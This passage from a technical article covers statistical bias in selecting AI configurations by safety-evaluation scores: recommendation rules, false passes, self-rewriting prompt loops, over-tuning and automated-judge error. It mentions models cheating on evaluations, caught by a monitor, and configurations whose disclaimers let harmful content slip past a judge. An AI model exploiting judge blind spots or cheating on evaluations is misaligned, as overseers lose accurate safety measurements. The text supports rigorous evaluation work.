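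The rule is much riskier for a release. The 0.2-point advantage in the example comes entirely from the assumed kernel, and if the filter behaves differently between the two tested thresholds, the data would not show it. Letham and colleagues count only observed configurations in their definition of utility, reasoning that people would not normally launch an unobserved one. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) adds the practical objection that the decision-maker would have to test the configurations the model predicts to be best anyway, to check the predictions. A developer should keep some budget to test the model's top untested configuration next.

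### The mean or a cautious quantile

The posterior mean and the pessimistic quantile minimise different things. Let f* be the best true score on offer, and let M_j and v_j be the posterior mean and standard deviation of configuration j. The expected regret of releasing j is

E[f* | data] − M_j

and since the first term does not depend on j, the highest posterior mean has the lowest expected regret. Now suppose that, with high probability, f_j is at least M_j − c × v_j for all configurations at once. Then

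regret = f* − f_j ≤ f* − (M_j − c × v_j)

and the configuration with the highest pessimistic quantile has the lowest guaranteed limit.

Wang and colleagues use an argument of this kind to choose their final recommendation, with c equal to the width of their confidence band. The same analysis favours an optimistic incumbent during the search. The two results are compatible because a wrong guess during the search wastes one test, while the final choice goes into use. They also widen the band because a variance estimated from a few repeats can be too low, which would make a poorly tested configuration look well established.

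The proof bounds regret from above, and the rule that minimises this bound may not minimise regret itself. A band that covers every configuration at once needs a large c, which makes the rule very cautious. Two comparisons, again with a group mean of 95% and a spread of 1 point, show how caution can help and hurt.

In the first case, one configuration passes 199 of 200 items and another passes 969 of 1,000. Their posterior means are almost equal, at 96.33% and 96.29%, but the true score has a 5.6% chance of being below 95% for the configuration tested on 200 items and a 1.2% chance for the one tested on 1,000. With any c above 0.17, the developer picks the one tested on 1,000 items. This lowers expected safety by 0.05 points and cuts the chance of releasing a worse-than-average configuration by almost four fifths.

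In the second comparison, one configuration scores 97.5% on 200 items and another scores 95.5% on 1,000. Their posterior means are 95.7% and 95.3%. With c = 1 the developer still picks the first, but with c = 2 the developer picks the second, although it is probably less safe. Over a million requests, the second is expected to fail about 4,000 more times than the first. Under a very cautious rule, the choice depends mostly on how much each configuration was tested, so a team that gives its favourite the longest test will tend to see it recommended.

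The mean is the better choice when harm is proportional to the number of failures and the developer can withdraw a bad release quickly. A cautious quantile makes more sense when a release is hard to reverse, or when one very unsafe system would do more harm than several slightly safer ones would prevent. It also helps when the candidates' test lengths differ greatly and nobody will retest the winner.

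If the budget allows another round of tests, the developer has less reason to penalise uncertainty, because the new results can expose a bad candidate before release. *Noisy Bayesian Optimization*, a set of LMU Munich lecture slides, lists repeated tests of the final choice as one safeguard, but warns that if the choice turns out badly, it is unclear how to find a better one. Retesting a shortlist of three or four configurations avoids that problem. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization*, a 2021 study of trial design, picks the tested configuration with the highest posterior mean, then evaluates it independently to get a fair estimate of its value.

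### Evidence and software defaults

Researchers have studied recommendation rules much less than rules for choosing what to test next. In *Comparison of Kriging-based algorithms for simulation optimization with heterogeneous noise*, Jalali, Van Nieuwenhuyse and Picheny (2017) compared several search algorithms under different patterns of unequal noise, using standard test functions and an inventory problem. According to Wang and colleagues, this work showed that a poor recommendation rule can cancel out the search's gains.

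Picheny, Wagner and Ginsbourger's 2013 paper, *A benchmark of kriging-based infill criteria for noisy optimization*, is less informative about this step because it compared ways of choosing the next test under equal noise, not ways of making the final recommendation. Still, the three most intuitive methods did poorly, which is a reason to distrust intuitive treatments of noise in general. Neither study involved language models, so the case for using the posterior mean in safety evaluation rests mainly on the arithmetic above.

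Wang and colleagues list some published methods that recommend the configuration with the best posterior quantile and others that recommend the one with the best sample mean. Two-stage stochastic optimisation, which uses the sample mean, uses part of each round's budget to retest earlier configurations. This makes choosing by sample mean less risky than it would be after single short tests.

By default, Ax returns the tested configuration with the best model prediction. However, its source code shows that it first checks by cross-validation how well the model predicts each result from the others. If the fit is poor, Ax logs a warning and returns the configuration with the best raw score instead. This fallback is likely with twenty unrelated prompts, because no model can predict one score from the rest. It doesn't worsen the choice if all tests are equally long, but if their lengths differ,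 it could lead the developer to choose the configuration with 50 passes out of 50.

Ax's figure for improvement over a baseline can also be too high, because Ax calculates it from the best raw score even when the recommendation comes from the model. In the running example, against a baseline with a true score of 95%, the figure would average about 3.6%, while the real improvement is about 1.1%. BoTorch, the library Ax is built on, supplies models and acquisition functions, but the user has to make the final choice.

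### Safety as a constraint

So far we have assumed that the developer wants the safest configuration, but many developers instead want the most useful configuration whose failure rate is within a set limit. For example, a developer might want the configuration that wrongly refuses the fewest harmless requests among those that fail on at most 2% of harmful requests. NEI handles such constraints during the search by sampling them, but the developer still needs a rule for choosing which configuration to recommend at the end.

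Any such rule needs the probability of feasibility, the chance that a configuration's true failure rate is within the limit. If the model describes the failure rate as normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation v_c, this probability is

P(feasible) = Φ((limit − μ_c)/v_c)

With several constraints that are independent given the data, the probabilities multiply.

Letham and colleagues describe two ways to use it. One picks the tested configuration with the highest value of

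(b − posterior mean) × P(all constraints met)

where the posterior mean is for the quantity to minimise, here the rate of wrong refusals, and b is a baseline value such as the worst acceptable rate. (They write the baseline as B, which here already stands for the shrinkage factor.) The other requires a probability of at least 1 − δ, often 95%, and picks the lowest posterior mean among the configurations that qualify.

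Suppose one configuration wrongly refuses 4% of harmless requests and has a 70% chance of meeting the safety limit, while another refuses 6% and has a 97% chance. The developer subtracts each refusal rate from a baseline, multiplies the result by the chance of meeting the limit, and picks the configuration with the higher product. With a baseline of 10%, the products are 4.2 and 3.9, so the developer would release the first configuration despite its 30% chance of being over the limit. With a baseline of 20%, the products are 11.2 and 13.6, so the developer would release the second. The choice changes at a baseline of about 11.2%.

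The baseline matters so much because the formula assigns a value of zero to any configuration that breaks the limit, the same as to a safe configuration that refuses at the baseline rate. That may be reasonable for server costs, but breaking a safety limit is usually far worse than refusing too often, and the developer would need a very high baseline to express that. An earlier version of Ax used this product by default and, unless the user chose a baseline, set it to the worst posterior mean among the tested configurations. With that default, adding one hopeless configuration that refuses 20% of harmless requests to the example would change which of the other two the software recommends.

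The 95% rule picks the second configuration whatever the baseline, and makes the accepted risk explicit. The developer has to decide whether the 95% applies to each constraint or to all of them together, because five independent constraints that each hold with 95% probability have only a 77% chance of all holding. There may also be no configuration that qualifies. Hernández-Lobato, Gelbart and colleagues (2015) note in *A General Framework for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search* that this can happen simply because there is too little data on the constraints. If it happens at the end of a search, the sensible response is to test more or release nothing, because even the configuration most likely to meet the constraints may be unlikely to meet them.

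When Ax works from raw scores, it checks constraints much more leniently. It excludes a configuration only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies beyond the limit. If the limit on wrong refusals is 5%, a configuration that wrongly refuses 17 of 200 harmless requests, or 8.5%, remains eligible. A developer who uses such a check for a safety limit keeps every configuration that hasn't been clearly shown to exceed it.

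### False passes

Comparing the measured failure rate with the limit is stricter than that, but like any release threshold it fails when there are many candidates. With a limit of 2% and 500 items, a configuration with a true failure rate of 3% passes 11.5% of the time, by failing at most 10 items. With twenty such configurations and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.115)²⁰ ≈ 0.91

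If the configurations share items and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.75, the chance is about 38% under a normal approximation.

A developer can release an unsafe configuration even when the pool contains good ones. Suppose ten configurations have a true failure rate of 1% and wrongly refuse 8% of harmless requests, while ten unsafe ones have a failure rate of 3% and refuse only 5%. The developer knows the refusal rates accurately and picks the passing configuration with the lowest rate. There is a 70% chance that at least one of the unsafe configurations passes, and the developer then releases an unsafe one because it refuses less. Safety and usefulness often trade off in this way, so the configurations that pass by luck tend to be the ones that look most useful.

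Requiring a 95% probability of feasibility prevents most of these errors. With a flat prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, a configuration qualifies only if it has at most four failures in 500 items, since four failures give a probability of 97% and five give 94%. A configuration with a true failure rate of 3% qualifies less than 0.1% of the time. In the mixed pool, the chance that any unsafe configuration qualifies falls from 70% to below 1%, and at least one safe configuration still qualifies in more than 99% of repetitions.

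The stricter rule is more likely to leave nothing to recommend when there are few candidates. A single configuration with a true failure rate of 1%, half the limit, qualifies only 44% of the time, and one with a rate of 1.5% only 13% of the time. The main way to make such configurations qualify more often is to run a longer test.

The probability of feasibility also depends on the prior. With a flat prior, a configuration that passes all 500 items has a more than 99.9% chance of meeting the 2% limit. With the beta prior from the running example, the same result gives an expected failure rate of 2.4% and only a 19% chance of meeting the limit. The flat prior overstates that chance if the configuration comes from a pool in which nearly every configuration fails about 5% of the time, and the beta prior understates it if the configuration has, say, a new and much better filter. A developer who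 can't defend either prior needs a test that guarantees a limit on the rate of false passes without using a prior.

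## What happens when a search reuses the same evaluation items

The bias calculations so far assume that the developer scores a pool of configurations and chooses from it once. In a longer search, the developer scores a few configurations, studies the results, designs new ones and scores those on the same 200 items, and may repeat this for weeks. The items then influence which configurations the developer designs, as well as which ones are kept.

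### Repeating a test

Running a configuration again on the same items produces new responses, so averaging several runs reduces the error from randomness in the responses. The error from the choice of items is the same in every run, so averaging does not reduce it.

In the running example, suppose that each part makes up half of the variance and that the errors of different configurations are independent. A single run on 200 items has a standard error of 1.54 points. Averaging ten runs on the same items lowers it to 1.14, and more runs cannot bring it below 1.09. Ten runs that each used a different set of 200 items would lower it to 0.49.

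If a developer enters ten runs on the same items into a Gaussian process as independent measurements, the model becomes far too confident. When the configurations' true scores have a spread of 1 point, the model would keep 81% of the configuration's lead over the group, although on average only 43% of that lead is real. The knowledge-gradient argument for retesting the leading configurations therefore holds in full only when the retests use fresh items.

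### How luck accumulates

Some of the bias comes from testing more configurations. Suppose the developer tests ten batches of twenty configurations, all with a true score of 95% and independent errors, and always keeps the best so far. This is the same as choosing the best of 200 configurations. On average, the selected configuration has 4.7 failures in 200 items after the first batch and 2.7 after the tenth, so the bias rises from 2.6 points to 3.6.

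The bias can grow much faster when each configuration builds on the last. Suppose the developer considers twenty small changes to one prompt, none of which affects the true score. On these particular 200 items, each change happens to shift the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of e = 0.5 points (one item), and the shifts add up. The developer tries the changes in turn and keeps those that raise the score. With normal errors, each change then adds on average

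E[max(0, ε)] = e/√(2π) ≈ 0.4e

After twenty changes, the score has risen by 20 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4 points, from 95% to 99%, while the true score has not changed. If the developer had kept only the best of the twenty changes, the bias would have been about 0.9 points. This is an extreme case, because real changes overlap and interact, but it shows why the formula for choosing one winner from K candidates can greatly underestimate the bias in a search that accumulates improvements.

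### A keep-if-better loop

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang measured this accumulation in language models that rewrite their own instructions. Each loop ran as follows:

1. The model receives its current instruction, a description of the task and four inputs that it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction.
2. The model answers the same n selection items under each version.
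3. The best version replaces the current instruction if it gets more of these items right. Otherwise the current instruction stays.
4. The loop returns to step 1, for twenty rounds in total.

The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (mathematics problems). For each task, Hu and Tang held out 600 items that they did not use to choose or rewrite instructions.

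In their model of one round, a candidate's measured gain over the incumbent is Δ + c + η, where c and η are the common and individual errors introduced earlier, except that c now also includes the incumbent's error. The true gain Δ varies between candidates with mean μ and standard deviation s. After the first round, μ is usually negative. In runs where every candidate also answered the held-out items, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites were better than the incumbent instruction. The model assumes fresh items in every round, so it strictly describes only the first round of a loop that reuses items.

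Hu and Tang wrote down the hypotheses and design of their main study before the first run. They used four combinations of model and task, with eight random seeds for each acceptance rule and selection-set size. The four failed inputs came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the evaluation. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for the plain "greedy" rule of step 3.

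| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

With 16 selection items, the loops' final scores on those items were 13 to 20 points higher than their held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in every row except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection-set score rose by 12.5 points over the run while held-out accuracy fell slightly. The smaller set also led to clearly worse instructions on TREC, but on GSM8K the difference was within the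 noise.

The bias, measured relative to the starting instruction, grew over the rounds. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten. With 256 items, the corresponding averages were 0.0, 0.7 and 1.7.

Most of these loops began with a one-sentence instruction, which is easy to improve. Hu and Tang also ran loops on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction, as a developer late in a project would. With 16 items, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains averaged 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the true gains 4.6 and 2.0. These averages cover eight seeds, four of which Hu and Tang added after seeing the results of the first four.

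### Lock-in

The bias grows more slowly in later rounds, which Hu and Tang propose to explain by a mechanism they call lock-in. The error in a measured gain is the candidate's error minus the incumbent's. Selection has made the incumbent's error positive, so a new candidate has to beat a score that is partly luck.

In the running example, suppose the incumbent has a true failure rate of 5% but failed only five of the 200 items, and a new candidate's errors are unrelated to the incumbent's. A candidate with a true failure rate of 4% then has a 9.5% chance of winning, compared with 72% if the incumbent had failed ten items, as expected from its true rate. A candidate with a true failure rate of 6% has a 0.6% chance, compared with 23%. A lucky incumbent therefore blocks most improvements, but it blocks an even larger share of changes for the worse. A close rewrite of the incumbent would share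 some of its luck on these items, and so would have a better chance of winning than an unrelated candidate with the same true failure rate.

The measurements fit this account. With 16 items, gains from changes accepted in the first round were overstated by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 predicted by the fresh-items model. The agreement holds only on average. For the smaller model on TREC, the overstatement was 1.9 points and the prediction was 5.9. Gains from changes accepted later, against an incumbent that had already won on the same items, were overstated by 5.2 points, while the fresh-items model predicted 9.7.

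The study does not establish that lock-in is the cause, because no experiment changed the incumbent's luck while holding all else constant. It also does not show whether lock-in makes a loop miss real improvements. In the later rounds, 14% of candidates appeared better than their incumbent by less than 1.8 points, which is within one standard error of zero even on 600 items. These candidates may have been slightly better and wrongly rejected, or they may not have been better at all.

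Drawing new selection items in every round would remove the incumbent's inherited advantage. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting, with 64 items and three seeds. With fresh items, the loop accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 when it reused items. A larger share of the changes were harmful, and the final true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three seeds are too few to be conclusive, and the loops with fresh items also had fewer valid candidates to choose from.

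Theory from another field makes the result less surprising. *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, by Arnold and Beyer, analyses a search that changes one solution at random and keeps the new version if it measures better. If the search never remeasures the current solution, that solution's recorded score becomes too high, so the search accepts fewer changes and stagnates for long periods. Yet its expected true gain per step is higher than if it remeasured the current solution at every step, and strong noise does not make that gain negative.

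Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, proved a similar result for a standard test problem, in which the score of a string of n bits is the number of ones before the first zero. If the search remeasures its current solution at every step, it is efficient only when the share of measurements affected by noise is at most of order (log n)/n², which is tiny for long strings. Without remeasuring, it tolerates noise in a constant share of measurements and still needs only about n² steps. Remeasuring hurts because any noisy remeasurement can make the search discard a good solution. If the search instead keeps the original score, it can recover from an inflated one by finding a solution that is really that good.

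Both proofs concern simple artificial problems, but they suggest that reusing items may help a keep-if-better search find good configurations even as it makes the reported score less reliable. With expected improvement, by contrast, a lucky incumbent changes which configuration the developer tests next and can steer the search away from good candidates.

### Stricter acceptance rules

If most proposed changes are harmful, it seems sensible to demand more than a bare improvement. For a single candidate on fresh items, the shrinkage formula gives the threshold directly. With a measurement error of standard deviation e, the posterior mean of the true gain is positive only if

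measured gain > −μ × e²/s²

Suppose changes to a prompt lower its true score by 1 point on average, with a spread of 1 point. If the errors of the old and new prompts on the same 200 items have a correlation of 0.75, e is 1.09 points and the threshold is 1.2 points. The developer should then accept the new prompt only if it has at least three fewer failures than the old one.

Hu and Tang tested several rules of this kind. One used the posterior mean, with μ and s from a pilot run. Another chose a candidate on half of the selection items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. A third, McNemar's test, required a statistically significant difference on the items where the two instructions disagreed.

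When decisions were replayed one at a time on 16 fresh items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. The posterior-mean rule did 0.77 points better than the greedy rule, mainly because it accepted changes in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44%. More than half of the changes the posterior-mean rule accepted were still harmful.

The advantage disappeared over whole runs on reused items. With 16 items, loops using the posterior-mean rule ended an average of 2.1 points below greedy loops, and those using the split-half rule ended 1.6 points below, though neither difference was statistically significant. McNemar's test was so strict that loops using it missed 7.4 and 12.3 points of available gain on TREC. Lock-in may explain the contrast, since a greedy loop on reused items already has a raised threshold and a stricter rule raises it further. The study could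 reliably detect only average improvements of about 3 points or more from the posterior-mean rule, so it cannot exclude a smaller benefit.

### Two prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang also tested two published tools that improve prompts automatically. MIPROv2 has a language model write a fixed set of instructions, then searches among them by Bayesian optimisation, scoring each choice on a validation set. These tests used 16 instructions and 24 trials. GEPA has a language model study failures and rewrite earlier instructions, and returns the version with the best validation score. Each GEPA run used 2,250 evaluations. The table gives averages over five seeds, in points.

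| Tool and task | Validation items | Gain in validation score | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

On Banking77 with 16 items, MIPROv2 returned programs that were 1.6 points worse than the starting program, although their validation scores implied a gain of 5 points. Bayesian optimisation could do little to correct this. Its 24 trials covered 16 instructions, so it must have tried some of them more than once, but repeating an instruction on the same items adds almost no information when responses are nearly deterministic. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for the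 best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the starting program.

MIPROv2 chose from almost identical instructions whether it had 16 or 256 validation items, so its true gain on TREC doubled with the larger set because selection improved. The doubling appeared in all five seeds. GEPA gained nothing measurable from the larger set because each candidate used more of the budget, which reduced the number of candidate programs it built from 91 to nine.

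The two tools also roughly indicate how much adaptive search adds to ordinary selection bias. For MIPROv2 with 16 items, the formula for choosing one winner predicted overstatements of 9.0 and 7.7 points, and the observed values were 5.5 and 6.6. For GEPA, it predicted 14.1 and 12.6, and the observed values were 26.5 and 18.8. MIPROv2's candidates existed before the search began, whereas GEPA derived later candidates from earlier winners on the same validation set. Five seeds leave wide margins of error, but the difference is in the expected direction. These figures concern the tools' internal scores, not GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

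### An audit on unused items

A developer can measure the accumulated bias by testing on a few items that the search never used. After 19 rounds of each loop, Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 such items. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search used with 16 selection items.

With 16 selection items, the loops' own estimates of their gains were 10.8 points too high on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. The audit's estimates had no bias and a root-mean-square error of 5.7 points. Shrinking each accepted gain using only the loop's own data removed almost all of the average bias but left a root-mean-square error of 10.7 points. This correction was too large on TREC and too small on the other two tasks, because luck that all candidates share on a reused set does not appear in the differences between their scores.

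A small audit can also be worse than no audit. With 256 selection items, the loops' own figures had an error of 4.7 points, while the 64-item audit had an error of 6.7 points because its sampling error was larger than the bias it removed. At a pass rate of 95%, a score on 64 items has a standard error of 2.7 points, more than half of the 5% failure rate that a safety developer wants to measure.

### Over-tuning in hyperparameter search

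Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when tuning hyperparameters. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned a classifier on each of 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples. The cross-validation error, which the search was minimising, fell throughout. The true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

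They also found that extra settings can make results worse. On thirteen standard datasets, they compared a classifier that has one scale setting for all input features with a version that has a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version did significantly worse on most of the datasets, even though it can imitate the simple one exactly and so its best possible result is at least as good. On a heart-disease dataset, its error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version, although it scored better on the measure used for tuning. For a safety developer, this is an argument against adding another filter threshold to the search when the selection set is small.

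Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave the harm a precise definition. In terms of true scores,

over-tuning = best true score among all incumbents so far − true score of the current incumbent

Over-tuning is a form of regret that counts only configurations the search selected and later replaced. If successive incumbents have true scores of 95%, 96.5% and 96%, over-tuning is 0.5 points, a third of the 1.5 points the search had gained. A search can have a large selection bias and no over-tuning, as long as each new incumbent is truly at least as good as the earlier ones.

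A reanalysis of tuning runs from seven earlier studies excluded those in which tuning had barely improved true performance at any point. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no over-tuning, while in about 10% the final configuration was worse than the first one tried. Over-tuning increased with the length of the search, then levelled off. Larger datasets and repeated cross-validation reduced it.

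Schneider and colleagues found that two Bayesian optimisation programs over-tuned slightly more often than random search, but the over-tuning was about a quarter smaller when it occurred. Neither program chose its incumbent by the posterior mean, although doing so sometimes improved the final configuration in a 2018 study by Lévesque. Schneider and colleagues also describe work by Schröder and others that distinguishes between bias from choosing a winner and bias that arises as the optimiser adapts to the validation data. Larger validation sets reduced the first, but the second could persist.

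One remedy is to draw a new split of the data into training and validation parts for every configuration. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) found that this often leads to better final models, especially when each configuration has only a single validation set. With a single validation set, Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling led to less over-tuning but a larger gap between the winner's validation score and its true performance. The larger gap fits the earlier finding that separate items give more selection bias than shared ones. The better models are compatible with the poor result of fresh items in Hu and Tang's loop because the two procedures treat the incumbent differently. Reshuffling measures each configuration only once, so a good incumbent keeps its score, whereas Hu and Tang's loop compared the incumbent with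 its rivals again on fresh items in every round.

Over-tuning is not inevitable. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), results on validation and test data improved together and stayed close throughout the search. Both stopped improving at the same time, which suggests that the search ran out of better configurations before it began to fit the noise.

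### What carries over to safety evaluations

None of these studies tests safety, and most of the language-model results come from accuracies far below 95%. At a true pass rate of 95%, the bias cannot exceed 5 points, because scores cannot exceed 100%. The closest match is GEPA on GSM8K, where the starting program already solved about 95% of problems. With 16 validation items, the validation score rose by 6.2 points, more than the true score could have risen, and the true score fell by 0.9 points. With 256 items, the validation score rose by 1.0 point and the true score fell by 0.4.

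Hu and Tang also scored answers by fixed rules and mostly used the model's most likely response, so their figures exclude most of the judge and response errors described earlier.

Safety developers also tend to read the failed items and write instructions to fix them. If a prompt fails ten of 200 items and the developer adds an instruction for each, the score may rise to 100% even if failures on similar unseen requests hardly change. In the main study, the examples of failures came from outside the selection set, which prevents this. In earlier exploratory runs, they came from the selection set, and the bias after ten rounds with 16 items was 16.5 points, compared with 13.6 in the main study. That difference is within the noise, and the two studies differed in other ways.

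*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studies a case closer to safety work, in which language models check AI-written clinical notes for omissions. In two of its three prompt searches, scores improved by 5 to 7 points on the 20 consultations used for selection, but this gain did not appear on 47 held-out consultations. The first search had already produced a prompt chosen for its selection score, and 21.9% of that prompt's results on new data were false alarms. In the third search, the researchers had decided to release a prompt only if it beat its baseline on the held-out consultations, and they released none.

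## When the evaluation is wrong in a consistent direction

The corrections so far treat a configuration's measurement error as luck, which averages out over enough fresh items and responses. Some errors never average out. If a judge does not recognise a certain kind of harmful answer, it passes that answer on every item and in every rerun. A configuration that tends to give such answers then scores too high, however long the test is. The measurement model needs another term for this:

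y = f(x) + b(x) + ε

Here b(x) is the systematic error in configuration x's score, the amount by which the measured score would still differ from the true score after a test of unlimited length. A positive b(x) makes the configuration look safer than it is.

If b is the same for every configuration, it changes the published number but not the choice. Arbuzov (2026) makes this point about leaderboards in *Decision System Engineering*, where only a bias toward particular models can change which one wins. When b differs between configurations, choosing the highest score favours configurations with a high b, just as it favours those with good luck.

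### What remains with unlimited items

Suppose the true scores have standard deviation s, the systematic errors average zero with standard deviation τ, and the two are independent and normal. With unlimited items ε disappears, and b takes the place that luck had in the earlier formula for configurations that really differ. The winner's score therefore exceeds its true score by

κ_K × τ²/√(s² + τ²)

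With s and τ both equal to 1 point and twenty configurations, the remaining bias is 1.87/√2, or about 1.3 points. Arbuzov's general formula for the winner's overstatement gives the same result. The bias is 0.4 points if τ is half a point and 3.3 if it is 2 points. Systematic error also makes the choice worse. Without it, an unlimited test would always find the best configuration, but with τ at 1 point the winner's true score is on average 0.5 points below the best available.

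The table shows what happens as the test gets longer, for configurations with an average true score of 95% and independent, normal errors.

| Items per configuration | Winner's bias from luck (points) | Winner's bias from systematic error (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

As the test gets longer, the total error in the winner's score falls, but the part due to systematic error grows. In a short test, random noise mostly determines which configuration wins. A longer test has less noise, so differences in the configurations' systematic error, b, have more influence on which one wins.

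If the same judge grades the held-out set, fresh items remove the effect of luck but not the judge's bias. With 200 items, the winner averages 98.9% on the selection set and 96.8% on fresh items, while its true score averages 95.9%. The developer may see the two-point drop and conclude that the winner's curse is gone, but the true failure rate is 4.1%, not the 3.2% measured on the held-out set.

Shrinkage has the same limitation because the scores contain only the sum f + b. Empirical Bayes treats all variance beyond the noise as real differences in safety. In the example, that variance is s² + τ², twice the correct value, so the method keeps 46% of the winner's lead when only 23% is real. Its corrected score also averages 96.8%. A developer who knew τ could add τ² to the noise variance, but no number of scores from the same judge can show how much of their spread comes from b. A Gaussian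 process fits the same sum. If neighbouring filter thresholds share a blind spot of the judge, their scores support each other, and the search then tests more configurations in that region. (This differs from the misspecified prediction models discussed earlier, because here the model can predict the measurements perfectly.)

Using fresh items in every round doesn't help either when a search accumulates small changes. If each of twenty edits to a prompt leaves true safety unchanged but shifts the judge's error by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, keeping the edits that raise the score adds about 1.6 points to it.

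When a judge misses failures, a longer test can make a false pass more likely. Under the earlier rule, a configuration passes if there is at least a 95% probability that it fails on at most 2% of items. Suppose a configuration truly fails on 3%, but the judge catches only 60% of its failures, so its measured rate is 1.8% on average. With a flat prior, it passes about 5% of the time on 500 items, 40% on 10,000 and more than 99% on 100,000.

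### How a judge's mistakes enter the score

An automated judge can miss a failure or raise a false alarm. Its sensitivity is the share of truly unacceptable responses that it marks as unacceptable, and its specificity is the share of truly acceptable responses that it passes. If the true failure rate is r, the judge reports on average

observed rate = sens × r + (1 − spec) × (1 − r)

and the systematic error in the pass rate is

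b = (1 − sens) × r − (1 − spec) × (1 − r)

which is the rate of missed failures minus the rate of false alarms. With a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 98% and a true failure rate of 5%, the judge catches 4 points of failures and adds 1.9 points of false alarms. The observed rate is 5.9%, so this configuration looks less safe than it is. The two kinds of mistake cancel at a true failure rate of 9.1%, and above that the same judge makes configurations look too safe.

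At low failure rates, specificity matters far more than sensitivity, because nearly all responses are acceptable and the judge can wrongly flag any of them. At a failure rate of 5%, a one-point difference in specificity between two configurations changes their scores as much as a 19-point difference in sensitivity. Specificity therefore only has to vary by about one point to produce a spread of 1 point in b, as in the example above. A prompt could cause that much variation by making the model discuss a danger at length before declining, if the judge wrongly flags such refusals.

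Imperfect judging does not by itself change the order of configurations. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for all of them, the observed failure rate is (1 − spec) + J × r, where r is the true failure rate and J = sens + spec − 1 is Youden's index. As long as J is positive, a higher true rate gives a higher observed rate. But J also scales down the differences between configurations while the noise hardly changes, so close comparisons depend more on chance.

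### A reversal

The ranking of two configurations can reverse when the judge is better at catching one's failures than the other's. Suppose configuration A truly fails on 5% of items and B on 6%, and the judge never raises a false alarm. It catches 80% of A's failures but only 50% of B's, perhaps because B surrounds harmful content with disclaimers. On average, the measured failure rates are then 4% for A and 3% for B, so B looks safer.

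| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 5% | 6% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Observed failure rate | 4% | 3% |

Under a normal approximation, a developer who picks the configuration with the lower observed rate releases B about 71% of the time with 200 separate items for each configuration, and about 96% of the time with 2,000 each.

Publishing the observed rates as lower bounds would not prevent this mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to find cheating in its evaluations, and estimated how many cases the monitor missed by checking it against examples that people had identified. AISI then described its figures as lower bounds, which is sound for reporting a single rate. Here, 4% and 3% are both correct lower bounds, but ranking the two configurations by them still gives the wrong order.

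### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the formula for r gives

r = (observed rate + spec − 1)/(sens + spec − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the reversal, it gives 4%/0.8 = 5% for A and 3%/0.5 = 6% for B, which restores the right order. It requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each configuration, which a developer can estimate only by having people label some of the responses the judge graded.

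Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges and derive a confidence interval that counts the uncertainty in those labels as well. (They treat a correct response as the positive result, so their sensitivity is the specificity used here.) Let o be the observed failure rate on n test items, and let people label m_F responses that turn out to be failures and m_A that turn out to be acceptable. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

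[o(1 − o)/n + r² × sens(1 − sens)/m_F + (1 − r)² × spec(1 − spec)/m_A]/J²

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. To make it reliable for small samples, Lee and colleagues add one right and one wrong verdict to each group of human labels and make similar adjustments to the test count and the centre of the interval. They also limit the interval to the range from 0 to 100%.

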